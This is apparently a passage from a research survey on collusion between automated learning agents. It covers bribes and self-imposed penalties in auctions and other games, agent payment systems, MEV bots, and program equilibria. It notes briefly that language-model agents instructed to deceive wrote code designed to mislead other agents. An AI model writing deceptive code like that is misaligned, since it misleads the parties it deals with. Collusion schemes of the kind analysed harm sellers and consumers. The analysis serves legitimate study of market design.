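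This argument holds only if the agents do not bid above their values. Suppose the rival values the item at 0.5 and its agent always bids 1.5, while the high agent always bids zero and gets its penalty back. The rival wins at a price of zero, and the high agent could win only by paying 1.5 for an item worth 1, so neither agent has any regret. The rival's user earns 0.5. If the two agents were programmed to settle on these bids, the counter-offer would be worthwhile. Agents that never overbid, such as those in Kolumbus and Nisan's simulations, could not settle on them.

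The low user could also start the scheme by binding its own agent to a bid above 1 and paying the high agent a small sum to bid zero. This is why the auction is unstable for every set of no-regret agents. Even if the agents drove revenue to zero without payments, leaving the high user nothing to gain, the low user would want to reverse the result. Kolumbus and colleagues note that without a cap on payments there would be no equilibrium, because each user would try to commit to the highest bid and pay the others to bid zero.

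The cap makes an equilibrium possible, but the theorem does not rule out other equilibria in which a different user wins. If the user with value 0.5 were the one to commit, revenue would still be zero and half of the item's value would be lost. Efficiency could therefore be lower than in the theorem's equilibrium.

### Bribes when values are private

Bribery can occur in second-price auctions even when bidders are not learning agents and do not know each other's values. *Bribing and Signalling in Second Price Auctions* (Eső and Schummer, 2002) studies a single auction between two bidders with private values. Before the auction, one bidder can offer the other a bribe for a binding promise to bid zero. If the other bidder rejects the offer, both bid truthfully.

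When the size of the bribe is fixed, there is always an equilibrium in which bidders with high values offer it and bidders with low values accept. An equilibrium without bribes also exists, but only if a bidder who receives an unexpected offer holds implausible beliefs about who would make it.

A bribe has to be larger when values are private. In the payment game, the user with the lower value knows it would lose anyway, so it accepts any positive sum. A bidder who does not know the briber's value might win by refusing, so the bribe has to cover the profit it would expect from refusing. For example, suppose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the bribe is 0.1. Eső and Schummer's conditions then imply that a bidder offers the bribe if its value is above about 0.11, and the other accepts if its value is below about 0.53. In about 9 percent of auctions, the item goes to the briber although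 the other bidder values it more. The full efficiency in Kolumbus and colleagues' theorem therefore depends partly on users knowing each other's values.

Marshall and Marx show that a cartel can also operate without observing any bids. In their scheme for the second-price auction, members report their values to a central coordinator before the auction. The member with the highest report pays the coordinator what the member with the second-highest report could have expected to earn as the cartel's only serious bidder. All members then share the expected proceeds. Unlike a payment policy, this scheme needs members who report their values and a coordinator who can collect the money.

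### Paying for a zero bid in the first-price auction

When mean-based agents converge in a first-price auction without payments between agents, the high user wins and pays about $v_2$. The high user earns $v_1 - v_2$ and the low user earns nothing.

The second-price scheme does not work in a first-price auction, because the winner pays its own bid. Suppose the high user bound its agent to a fixed bid $x$ below $v_2$. The low agent could earn $v_2 - x$ by bidding just above $x$, so the high user would have to pay it at least that much to bid zero. The price and the bribe would then total at least $x + (v_2 - x) = v_2$, which is what the high user paid before. To gain anything, the high user needs its agent's bids to be unpredictable, so that the low agent cannot count on winning with a bid slightly above zero.

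Kolumbus and colleagues analyse a policy with no penalty. The high user pays $\eta$, which is between 0 and $v_2$, when the low agent bids zero, and nothing otherwise. Ties go to the high agent. The researchers show that the game between the two agents has a unique Nash equilibrium, in which both randomize.

Let $F_1(x)$ be the probability that the high agent bids $x$ or less. The low agent earns $\eta$ from bidding zero. If it bids some positive $x$, it wins with probability $F_1(x)$ and keeps $v_2 - x$. It will randomize between these bids only if they all earn the same, so

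$$F_1(x) = \frac{\eta}{v_2 - x}$$

This reaches 1 at $x = v_2 - \eta$, which is therefore the highest bid that either agent makes.

Let $G_2(x)$ be the probability that the low agent bids $x$ or less. If the high agent bids $x$, it wins with probability $G_2(x)$ and keeps $v_1 - x$. The bribe depends only on the low agent's bid, so it does not affect which bid is best for the high agent. A bid of $v_2 - \eta$ always wins and keeps $v_1 - v_2 + \eta$. The high agent's other bids must earn the same, so

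$$G_2(x) = \frac{v_1 - v_2 + \eta}{v_1 - x}$$

The high user keeps $v_1 - v_2 + \eta$ from the auction on average and pays $\eta$ in a share $G_2(0)$ of the rounds, which leaves

$$U_1 = v_1 - v_2 + \frac{\eta\,(v_2 - \eta)}{v_1}$$

A larger bribe lowers the bids, but it costs more each time and the low agent collects it more often. The best choice for the high user is $\eta = v_2/2$. The payoffs are then

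$$U_1 = v_1 - v_2 + \frac{v_2^2}{4v_1}, \qquad U_2 = \frac{v_2}{2}$$

### The example with values of 1 and 0.5

With these values, the best bribe is 0.25. The high agent bids zero half the time, the low agent bids zero three quarters of the time, and neither bids more than 0.25. The high user's payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.5625, and the low user's from 0 to 0.25.

The seller's revenue falls from 0.5 to about 0.098. Kolumbus and colleagues do not give this last figure, but it follows from their distributions. If the agents randomize independently, the winning bid is $x$ or less with probability $F_1(x)G_2(x)$, so the average winning bid is

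$$\int_0^{0.25}\left[1 - F_1(x)\,G_2(x)\right]dx = 0.25 - 0.375\ln 1.5 \approx 0.098$$

The low agent wins about 18 percent of the auctions. Each time, the item goes to someone who values it at 0.5 instead of 1, so about 9 percent of the total value is lost. This is close to the maximum loss under the high user's best bribe. Kolumbus and colleagues calculate that maximum as 8.96 percent, reached when the low value is about 0.51 of the high one.

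| Values of 1 and 0.5 | High user | Low user | Seller | Lost value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price, truthful bids | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Second-price, multiplicative weights, no payments | 0.73 | 0 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Second-price, equilibrium with payments | almost 1 | almost 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First-price, mean-based agents, no payments | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| First-price, bribe of 0.25 for a zero bid | 0.5625 | 0.25 | 0.098 | 0.090 |

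In the second-price auction, nearly all the gain goes to the user who pays the bribe. In the first-price auction, the user who receives the bribe gains four times as much as the one who pays it. About 0.19 of the low user's 0.25 comes from bribes, and the rest is profit from the auctions its agent wins.

The high user gains only 0.0625, so a fixed cost of arranging the payments or a modest risk of a fine might deter a real bidder. These obstacles would discourage bribery less in the second-price auction, where the high user gains 0.5 over truthful bidding and about 0.27 over what multiplicative-weights agents achieve by themselves.

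### Whether learning agents bid as predicted

These distributions describe a Nash equilibrium, which no-regret agents need not reach, but the predicted upper limit on bids, $v_2 - \eta$, eventually holds whichever no-regret algorithms the agents use. The low agent can always earn $\eta$ by bidding zero, whereas a bid above $v_2 - \eta$ earns less than $\eta$ even if it wins. So the low agent stops making such bids, and the high agent then has no reason to make them either. With a bribe of 0.25 in the example, revenue therefore cannot stay above 0.25.

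Kolumbus and colleagues also prove that if the play of mean-based agents converges, each agent's distribution of bids matches the formula above, and both users get their Nash payoffs. The proof is by contradiction. If the high agent bid so low that some positive bid earned the low agent more than $\eta$, the low agent would stop bidding zero, and the bribes would stop. That would leave an ordinary first-price auction, where mean-based agents can converge only to prices near $v_2$, which is above the highest bid either agent would make. A similar argument determines the low agent's distribution. If its bids were any lower than predicted, the high agent would abandon its own highest bids, and the high agent's distribution would no longer match the formula.

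The two agents' bids can still be correlated. In the example, the users' payoffs add up to 0.8125 with or without correlation. The remaining 0.1875 is divided between the seller's revenue and the value lost when the low agent wins. Correlation can change that division, so the revenue figure of 0.098 is exact only for independent bids. In either case, the seller cannot get more than 0.1875.

Kolumbus and colleagues also simulated 100,000 first-price auctions between two agents that used Hedge, the exponential-weights method, with values of 1 and 0.5 and a bribe of 0.25. The agents' long-run bids closely followed the two formulas. When the researchers varied the ratio of the values, how often each agent won also matched the prediction, in which the low agent's share of wins rises from zero, when its value is a tiny fraction of the other's, to 3/8, when the values are nearly equal. Two other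 algorithms gave similar results, and the results varied little between runs.

Because the researchers set the payment policy in these simulations, the results are good evidence of how common algorithms respond to a bribe, but not of whether users would find and choose the best policy.

### When both users choose their payments

The payoffs of 0.5625 and 0.25 hold if only the high user pays. Kolumbus and colleagues use this case to derive a limit that applies to every equilibrium with two bidders and mean-based agents. They do not show that the case is itself an equilibrium between the users, since the low user might have a profitable response.

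Whatever the low user's policy is, the high user can return every payment it receives and add a bribe of $v_2/2$ for a zero bid. The agents then face the same payoffs as if only the high user offered payments. The high user's payoff in any equilibrium must therefore be at least $v_1 - v_2 + v_2^2/(4v_1)$, or it would switch to this policy. This is more than the $v_1 - v_2$ it would earn without payments, so any equilibrium must involve payments. Kolumbus and colleagues show that the low user also gains, and both users' gains come at the seller's expense.

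In the example, the high user gets at least 0.5625 in every equilibrium, which leaves less than 0.4375 for the seller. This guarantee is much weaker than the figure of 0.098 might suggest. The theorem proves that payments reduce revenue in every equilibrium, but not that they always eliminate most of it. It also does not identify which equilibrium the users would reach.

With more than two bidders, Kolumbus and colleagues prove only that the first-price auction is not stable for mean-based agents. Paying the second bidder to bid zero would be pointless if a third bidder were willing to pay $v_3$. So the high user pays the second bidder to bid $v_3$ instead, and the two agents randomize between $v_3$ and $v_2 - \eta$. The best bribe is $(v_2 - v_3)/2$, and the high user's gain is

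$$\frac{(v_2 - v_3)^2}{4\,(v_1 - v_3)}$$

If a third bidder with a value of 0.4 joins the example, the best bribe falls from 0.25 to 0.05, and the high user's gain falls from 0.0625 to about 0.004. Winning bids stay between 0.4 and 0.45, so the seller loses at most a fifth of its revenue. The auction is still formally unstable, but this bribe hardly seems worth arranging. A cleverer policy that also paid the third bidder might do more damage, but the theorem does not quantify it.

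In the second-price auction, a third bidder does not protect the seller in this way. The high user needs to pay each rival only a tiny sum, because no rival could profit by outbidding an agent that always bids $v_1$. A seller who worries about payments between agents therefore has a strong reason to prefer the first-price format when several bidders have similar values.

### Comparison with the lowest revenue possible without payments

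Theorists already knew that the first-price auction has coarse correlated equilibria with low revenue. Feldman, Lucier and Nisan (2016), in *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions*, found that this revenue can fall to $1 - 2/e$ of the second-highest value, or about 26 percent, but no lower, for any number of bidders and any values.

This minimum occurs with two bidders who both value the item at 1. They always make the same bid as each other, and that bid is $x$ or less with probability

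$$F(x) = \frac{1/e}{1 - x}, \qquad 0 \le x \le 1 - \frac{1}{e}$$

Each bidder wins half of the auctions and earns $1/e$ on average, about 0.37. A bidder who switched to any fixed bid $x$ in the range would win with probability $F(x)$ and keep $1 - x$ from each win, which also averages $1/e$, so neither bidder has regret.

Kolumbus and colleagues point out that the formula for $F$ is the same as the one for the payment game when both values are 1 and $\eta = 1/e$. They also write that since Feldman and colleagues' result, nobody had described a natural process by which bidders would reach any of these collusive equilibria. Payments provide such a process, which leads each agent to the same distribution of bids.

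The match applies to each agent's bids taken separately, not to how the two agents' bids are related. In Feldman and colleagues' equilibrium, the two bids are always identical, so the seller's average revenue equals each agent's average bid. In the payment game, the bids usually differ and the seller receives the higher one, which raises average revenue from 0.26 to $(1 - 1/e)^2$, or about 0.40.

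The high user's best bribe is instead $\eta = 0.5$, which lowers the seller's revenue to 0.25, slightly below the lowest revenue that no-regret agents could reach without payments. The difference is greater when the values are 1 and 0.5. Feldman and colleagues' bound then guarantees the seller at least 0.13 without payments, and the true minimum may be higher because their worst case has two equal values. With the best bribe, the seller gets about 0.098. Payments can therefore make the seller worse off than any tacit collusion between no-regret agents in the same auction.

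Without payments between bidders, minimum revenue rises quickly with the number of bidders. Feldman and colleagues show that if $n$ bidders share the same value, revenue is at least $1 - n/e^{\,n-1}$ of that value, which is 59 percent for three bidders and 91 percent for five. Zhang (2026), in *Coarse Revenue Guarantee in First Price Auction and Beyond*, finds that revenue also has a positive minimum that grows with the number of bidders when the item is worth the same to everyone but bidders have different information about it. The worst case is again identical bids. Neither guarantee covers bidders who can pay each other.

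Payments also remove the protection that low swap regret provides. Feldman and colleagues prove that every correlated equilibrium of the first-price auction brings in at least the second-highest value, so agents with no swap regret cannot push revenue below it. But a bribe changes the game. Once the low agent can earn 0.25 by bidding zero, bidding above 0.25 is a mistake by any measure of regret, so even an agent with no swap regret will learn to avoid it.

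## When agents gain by paying each other in other games

Agents can profit from paying each other in many games besides auctions. The prisoner's dilemma shows why. Liu and colleagues use the version below, in which each cell lists the row user's payoff first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 1 |
| Row defects | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

Defecting is dominant for both agents, so no-regret agents learn to defect and each user earns 0.2. Suppose the row user pays the column agent 0.21 whenever the column agent cooperates and the row agent defects. Against a defector, the column agent then earns 0.21 from cooperating and 0.2 from defecting, so it learns to cooperate. The row user's payoff rises to 0.79.

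Kolumbus and colleagues show that such an arrangement can be an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium of the payment game. As in the second-price auction, the row user also has to penalize its own agent, in this case for cooperating, so that the column user cannot bribe it to cooperate. The column user could at most refund the penalty, and the row agent would still do better by defecting. In a mirror-image equilibrium, the column user pays and the row agent cooperates.

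The users' total payoff is 1 in either case, up from 0.4 but short of the 1.2 that mutual cooperation would bring. The row user has no reason to pay for mutual cooperation, because a column agent that faces a cooperator can earn 1 by defecting and would need a payment of 0.4 on top of the 0.6 it earns by cooperating. That would leave the row user with 0.2, the same as it earned at the start.

### The profitability test

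Let $x$ be the agents' long-run play without payments, and suppose user $i$ wants to replace it with a particular joint action $y$. Write $w$ for the total payoff of all players, and $u_j^{BR}(y)$ for the most that player $j$ could earn if everyone else played their part in $y$. Each other agent $j$ must earn at least $u_j^{BR}(y)$, or it will learn to do something else. User $i$ pays the others just enough to reach that level and keeps the rest:

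$$w(y) - \sum_{j\neq i} u_j^{BR}(y)$$

Without payments, user $i$ earned $w(x) - \sum_{j\neq i} u_j(x)$. Its gain is the difference between the two:

$$w(y) - w(x) - \sum_{j\neq i} R_j(x,y), \qquad R_j(x,y) = u_j^{BR}(y) - u_j(x)$$

Kolumbus and colleagues call $R_j(x,y)$ the comparative regret of player $j$. It measures how much more $j$ could earn than at $x$ by best-responding when the others play $y$. User $i$ therefore profits from inducing $y$ exactly when moving from $x$ to $y$ raises the total payoff by more than the sum of the other players' comparative regrets.

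In the example, moving from mutual defection to the outcome where only the column agent cooperates raises the total by 0.6. The column player's comparative regret is zero, because its best response to a defector still earns 0.2, so the row user gains almost 0.6. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation raises the total by 0.8, but the column player's comparative regret is also 0.8, so the row user gains nothing.

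The test also shows an exception to Kolumbus and colleagues' statement that no payment is profitable in the prisoner's dilemma if a lone defector earns at most twice as much as each player earns from mutual defection. Suppose each player earns 1 from mutual defection and 1.9 from mutual cooperation, while a lone defector earns 2 and a lone cooperator earns nothing. A user who binds its own agent to cooperate, and pays the other agent slightly more than 0.1 to do the same, earns almost 1.8 instead of 1.

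### What it costs to make an outcome dominant

Raising every agent's payoff to its best-response payoff makes $y$ an equilibrium, but the agents might still settle on a different one. The payer can rule that out at no extra cost by making each agent's part in $y$ a dominant strategy.

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, study an outsider who cannot change the rules of a game but can promise the players money that depends on what they do. A $k$-implementation is a set of promises that leads rational players to the desired outcome and costs the outsider at most $k$ when they get there. The lowest possible cost of inducing an outcome $z$ is

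$$k(z) = \sum_{i} \max_{x_i}\left[u_i(x_i, z_{-i}) - u_i(z)\right]$$

This is the sum of what each player gives up by playing its part in $z$. To make each part a dominant strategy, the outsider must also promise money for cases in which other players deviate, but it never has to pay that money because nobody deviates.

In one of Monderer and Tennenholtz's examples, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow server. An agent alone on a server earns 6 if it is the fast one and 4 if it is the slow one. If they share a server, each earns half as much. An outsider promises to pay agent 1 10 if both choose the fast server, and agent 2 10 if both choose the slow one. Choosing the fast server is now dominant for agent 1, and choosing the slow one is dominant for agent 2, so they split up and the outsider pays nothing. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that an outcome costs nothing to induce if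 and only if it is already a Nash equilibrium.

A user inside the game pays less than an outsider would, because it does not need to compensate itself. To induce mutual cooperation in the first example, an outsider would pay each player 0.4, while the row user would pay 0.4 only to the column agent and control its own agent with a penalty. Kolumbus and colleagues put the insider's long-run cost at $k(y) - R_i(y,y)$. However, the insider must fund its payments from its own earnings.

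Some outsiders can make money this way. *Game Manipulators* (2023) describes an outsider who offers a player a binding contract for a fee. In the paper's example, the player does best to accept, and the outsider earns 3. If the player declined, the outsider would have to pay out 2.

### Games with better and worse equilibria

Inducing a Nash equilibrium costs nothing in the long run, so any user who would earn more in that equilibrium profits from inducing it. If the equilibrium has a higher total payoff than the agents' current play, at least one user must earn more there.

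Suppose the two agents in the server example each choose the fast server with probability 0.8. This is a Nash equilibrium in which each earns 3.6. If one user penalizes its own agent for choosing the slow server, the other agent learns to use the slow one. Both users gain, with the first earning 6 and the other 4. But each user would rather be the one on the fast server, and if both penalize their agents, each earns only 3.

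Kolumbus and colleagues prove that a finite game is not stable if some coarse correlated equilibrium has a lower total payoff than the best Nash equilibrium in which no player randomizes. Stability must hold for every set of no-regret agents, so the theorem shows only that some agents would give their users a reason to pay. Agents that already reach the best equilibrium might not. A game with only one equilibrium can also be unstable, as the prisoner's dilemma shows.

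### Two players

In a two-player game, a user who binds its agent to one action becomes a Stackelberg leader, a player who commits first and leaves the other to respond. Kolumbus and colleagues consider finite two-player games with only one coarse correlated equilibrium, in which neither player randomizes. They prove that such a game is unstable for any no-regret agents if the payoffs depend on which player leads.

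Either of the two firms from the opening section can act as a leader by penalizing its agent for any output other than 1/4. Its profit then rises from 1/36 to 1/32, as it did for the firm that lied to its agent about costs, and its rival's profit falls from 1/36 to 1/64.

That loss is consistent with another of their theorems, which holds that every equilibrium of a two-player payment game leaves both users at least as well off as they would be without payments. The theorem applies only to equilibria, and here only one firm has moved. A user who is worse off can refund every payment it receives and make none of its own. The agents then face the original payoffs again and, in the model, return to their original play. If the rival firm refunds the penalty, both firms go back to earning 1/36, so an arrangement can last only if it gives each of them at least that much.

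### A third player, and people with no agent in the game

A third user cannot protect itself in this way, because it can refund only the payments its own agent receives. For example, a third user in the first prisoner's dilemma might earn 0.3 when the other two agents defect and nothing otherwise. The row user's bribe then raises the total payoff from 0.7 to 1, but the third user loses 0.3. The third user could pay the column agent to keep defecting, but would offer at most 0.3. The row user could outbid it by paying 0.5 and still earn 0.5, compared with 0.2 if both defect.

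People who have no agent in the game cannot make a counter-offer, and the total payoff doesn't include their gains or losses. Suppose payments led the two firms to cut their combined output from 1/3 to the monopoly level of 1/4. Their joint profit would rise from 1/18 to 1/16. Consumer surplus, which is what buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay, would fall from 1/18 to 1/32, a loss three and a half times as large as the firms' gain.

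So the same theorems can describe a gain in welfare or a successful cartel. Two users who share servers more sensibly gain without anyone else having to lose. In an auction, the seller is outside the deal, and most of what the bidders gain comes out of the seller's revenue.

### Side payments between fully rational players

Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie analysed side payments between rational players, rather than learning agents, in *Endogenous games and mechanisms* (2005). The players simultaneously make binding offers of payments that depend on everyone's actions, and then play the game once. Each player knows all the payoffs, and contracts cost nothing to write. Jackson and Wilkie found that even under these conditions, the players do not always reach an efficient outcome.

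*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) illustrates the problem with a version of Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve.

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Row swerves | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Row goes straight | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The total payoff is highest, at 3, when the row player swerves and the column player goes straight. But the row player can promise to pay the column player 20 only in that outcome. Swerving would then leave the row player with −19 if the column player went straight, so going straight becomes the row player's dominant strategy and the column player has to swerve. The row player earns 2 instead of 1 and never pays the 20, but the total payoff falls from 3 to 2.

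This promise works like the penalties that users impose on their own agents. The profitability test gives the same answer. The total falls by 1, but the column player's comparative regret is −2, so the row player gains 1. In the payment game, the column user could refund the 20 and restore the agents' original play. Refunding is less reliable among rational players because the restored game, Chicken, has more than one equilibrium, and the players might not return to the same one.

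Geffner and colleagues propose that players commit to payments in small, capped steps and continue only while everyone agrees. If anyone deviates, the others stop and play an equilibrium that is worse for everyone. The cap is low enough that one more promise can't destroy that equilibrium. Except in some degenerate cases, the protocol lets players reach any division of the maximum total payoff that makes everyone better off than in the original equilibrium. It may be useful to users who want to share gains fairly, but a user who expects to move first and bind their own agent has less reason to adopt it.

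### How long users must wait, and what they must know

Users have to keep their policies fixed while the agents learn, which can take longer when the bribe is small. Take an exponential-weights agent with two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, whose rival always defects. If the bribe makes cooperating better than defecting by 0.1 per round, the regret bound from the opening section guarantees that the agent will cooperate at least 90 percent of the time, on average, over about 28,000 rounds. If the difference is only 0.01, the same guarantee takes 100 times as many rounds. Agents may learn faster in practice than the bound guarantees.

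An advertising platform could run 28,000 auctions within a day, but a government that buys supplies once a year will never run that many. The theory also doesn't cover users who change their policies as quickly as the agents learn. Kolumbus and colleagues do not model how users would find an equilibrium, but the no-payment outcome breaks down once a user tries a payment and sees its earnings rise.

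The users must also know each other's payoffs to work out how much to pay. In the simple case where a polluter harms a victim who cannot harm it back, Jackson and Wilkie found that payments can support the efficient outcome, because the victim can calculate the smallest payment that will change the polluter's behaviour. *Bargaining Mechanisms for One-Way Games* (2015) points out that this result fails when payoffs are private.

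Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by basing each payment on the payer's own payoffs. A player promises another no more than the most it could lose if the other deviated. In games made up of separate two-player interactions, such payments can support any outcome with the highest total payoff. In the first prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player could promise the other 0.4 for cooperating, and the two payments would cancel out. No player then gains by changing only its promises or only its action, but a player who changes both might still gain unless a mediator requires everyone to accept the whole arrangement or none of it.

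Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* that an outsider can also learn no-regret agents' payoffs to any desired precision by observing the agents, sending them signals and paying them. The number of rounds required grows only polynomially with the size of the game. The outsider can then steer the agents to an equilibrium of its choice. A user inside the game has less freedom to experiment, because it pays for each trial and competes with the agents it is studying. Still, the result suggests that keeping payoffs secret is weak protection on its own.

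### Whether users keep their promises

Trust matters less when agents learn from experience. If a user stops paying, the other agent earns less from cooperating and gradually returns to defecting, so the user benefits from cheating only for a while. When players meet only once, they need some form of enforcement, such as an escrow.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what language-model agents do when they can rely on enforcement. Six models played four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. All of them defected throughout when they had no way to arrange cooperation. The paper then tested repeated play, reputations, a mediator who could act for the players, and contracts that made payments depend on the players' actions. Contracts and mediation led to the most cooperation among capable models. The models usually justified their choices at least partly by self-interest,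 so a user would not need to give them cooperative goals. These agents also don't need a long learning phase if they can read a contract and work out what it pays.

### Payment systems for AI agents

In 2025 and 2026, companies built several systems that let software agents hold and send money. Coinbase launched x402 in May 2025. As Stellar describes it, when an agent requests something from a server, the server replies with a price, the agent authorizes a payment in a stablecoin (a digital token tied to a currency), and the server delivers it. The agent needs no account or subscription. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. According to Coinbase's *Google Agentic Payments Protocol + x402*, agents that combine the two systems can pay other agents on their users' behalf.

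The Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and Stripe is narrower. It lets agents buy from shops, and Splunk's *The Agent Economy* reports that OpenAI narrowed it in 2026 to focus on large retailers. Fenwick's *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* highlights that companies still lack a settled way to verify that a user authorized a particular payment. A user accused of bribing a rival could exploit this by claiming that the agent acted alone.

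The sums are small so far. OpenZeppelin (2026) reported in July that x402 had handled 75 million transactions worth $24 million over 30 days, or about 32 cents each. Stablecoin Insider's *AI Agents for Stablecoins in 2026* gives almost identical figures for the 30 days to August 25, which suggests either very steady use or a counter that had stopped updating. Neither source separates payments between rivals from ordinary purchases. Many of the bribes described here would need only small transfers, which could easily look like purchases of data.

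### Bots that pay for the order of transactions

Trading bots on blockchains already make payments that depend on what the recipient does. *Maximal Extractable Value* (2025), from the European Union's financial markets regulator, ESMA, describes this practice. Maximal extractable value (MEV) is the profit available to someone who can reorder, insert or leave out transactions in a block, the batch of transactions that a blockchain adds at one time. A blockchain has no single queue, and anyone can usually see the waiting transactions. On Ethereum, bots called searchers scan them for opportunities and bid in a sealed-bid auction for where their own transactions are placed.

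In a sandwich attack, a bot sees that someone is about to make a large purchase. The bot pays to have its own purchase of the same asset go through just before the victim's, which raises the victim's price, and its sale just after. In arbitrage, a bot buys an asset on one exchange and sells it at a higher price on another, which brings the two prices together. ESMA reports average monthly revenues on Ethereum of $16.8 million from sandwich attacks and $20.2 million from arbitrage.

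Competition forces the bots to give up much of this money. ESMA says searchers often pay most of their revenue, sometimes 90 percent or more, to the block proposers, who have the final say over what goes into a block. Figures from the data firm EigenPhi imply that bots kept about 43 percent overall between December 2022 and January 2025, though EigenPhi discloses little about its method.

MEV is good evidence that bots can make conditional payments quickly and at scale. It is weaker evidence that they would bribe competitors, since the money goes to whoever controls the order of transactions. This is more like a bidder paying the auctioneer to see the other bids and go last.

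MEV also shows how a payment can help or harm people outside the deal. Arbitrage makes prices more consistent across exchanges, whereas a sandwich attack takes its profit from another trader, who may never notice. ESMA warns that even useful kinds of MEV can raise costs for ordinary users, because bots bid up the fees for space in a block. The EU's main law on crypto-assets does not mention MEV, although it requires firms to report suspicious transactions. ESMA found very few enforcement actions over MEV.

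## Binding commitments and contracts that react to other contracts

A commitment can change other players' behaviour without any payment. One player fixes its response in advance, and the others adjust to it.

In an example from *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023), one player holds a coin and can keep it or hand it over. The other player then chooses whether to start a nuclear war that would destroy both. Without commitments, the first player keeps the coin, because the second would not start a war once it could no longer get the coin. But if the second player can commit in advance to start the war unless it receives the coin, the first player hands it over and there is no war. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) credits the idea to Thomas Schelling, who argued in 1956, long before smart contracts, that a bargainer can gain from an irreversible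 commitment to a conditional choice.

### Leaders and followers

A Stackelberg leader, such as the firm that bound its agent to an output of 1/4, commits to one strategy, and the followers respond to it. In reverse Stackelberg play, the leader instead commits to a rule that sets its response to each strategy the followers might choose, so it can punish choices it wants to deter.

Landis and Schwartzbach illustrate the difference between Stackelberg and reverse Stackelberg commitments with the secret letters in which British prime ministers tell submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. A public letter ordering retaliation would be a Stackelberg commitment. A reverse Stackelberg commitment would depend on the enemies' orders. Britain would order no retaliation if its enemies ordered none, and would otherwise strike first.

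A learning agent behaves like a follower even without a contract. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that a player who repeats a fixed strategy against a no-regret agent can earn, on average, almost as much as a Stackelberg leader, because the agent learns the best reply from experience.

This matters in the first-price auction with values of 1 and 0.5, where the high user again has to keep its bids unpredictable. Suppose its agent uses the same distribution as under a bribe of $c$, bidding $x$ or less with probability

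$$F(x) = \frac{c}{0.5 - x}, \qquad 0 \le x \le 0.5 - c$$

Every positive bid in this range then earns the low agent $c$, and a tiny adjustment to $F$ makes it prefer the lowest of them. The high user earns $0.5 - c + c\ln(0.5/c)$, which is largest, at 0.568, when $c$ is about 0.068. This is slightly more than the 0.5625 it gets from the best bribe, and it pays its rival nothing. The seller's revenue falls from 0.5 to about 0.30, compared with 0.098 under the bribe.

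The guarantee is weaker when there are several followers. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a game with two learning agents in which the leader earns less than its Stackelberg value, because the learners need not reach a Nash equilibrium between themselves.

### Programs that read each other's code

Commitments can also be mutual. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004. Each player submits a program that takes the other program's code as input and outputs an action. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea further.

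Tennenholtz's CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation pays 0.6 each and mutual defection pays 0.2, two players who submit CliqueBot each earn 0.6. If one of them submits anything else, the other's CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched earns at most 0.2. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium between programs, although defecting is dominant in the original game. According to *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), program equilibria can support any individually rational outcome, meaning one that gives each player at least what it could guarantee for itself. In an auction, these outcomes include ones in which the bidders pay very little.

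CliqueBot fails to cooperate if the two programs differ by a single character. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", avoids this problem by cooperating if it finds a mathematical proof, up to a set length, that its opponent will cooperate. Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if the permitted proofs are long enough, even though each needs a proof that the other will cooperate.

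Another approach is to cooperate outright with a small probability and otherwise simulate the opponent and copy its action. Between two players, the chain of simulations eventually ends, but with three, each simulation can start almost two more on average, so the simple version may run forever (*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, 2024).

Reading code was difficult in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes an early tournament in which analysing programs was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. Language models have made this easier. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right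 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent after the researchers scrambled every name in the code. Current models are probably better, but these strategies were not written to fool a reader. When agents wrote programs for each other to read, those told to deceive sometimes produced code designed mainly to mislead.

Agents may also see only part of each other's code, or know only that they run on the same model. In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments, programs cooperated more when each had more information about the other.

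### Contracts that depend on other contracts

A smart contract is a blockchain program that its creator cannot change after deploying it. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) represents a game with such contracts as a tree in which each branch is a possible move. A player who deploys a contract cuts off some of its own future branches. The cut must leave a way to finish the game and must remove the same moves from any positions the player cannot tell apart.

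Players deploy their contracts in a fixed order before the game begins, and everyone can read them. The first contract can cut the game tree differently depending on which contracts the others deploy after it. A game with one contract is equivalent to Stackelberg play, and a game with two is equivalent to reverse Stackelberg play.

Finding the best contract is computationally hard in general. Even with one contract and three players who cannot see all of each other's moves, the problem is NP-complete, which means that no efficient method is known. This difficulty gives a seller little protection, because a bidder needs only a contract that beats ordinary bidding, and bidders can copy one that somebody else has worked out. Landis and Schwartzbach point out that the contract can also avoid analysing other contracts by checking whether the other players have deployed an exact copy of a specified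 program, much as CliqueBot does.

### A lottery in place of an auction

*Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) applies this model to a first-price auction of $m$ identical items. Each of the $n$ bidders wants one item and knows the others' values. Normally, the $m$ bidders with the highest values win by bidding just above the highest losing value.

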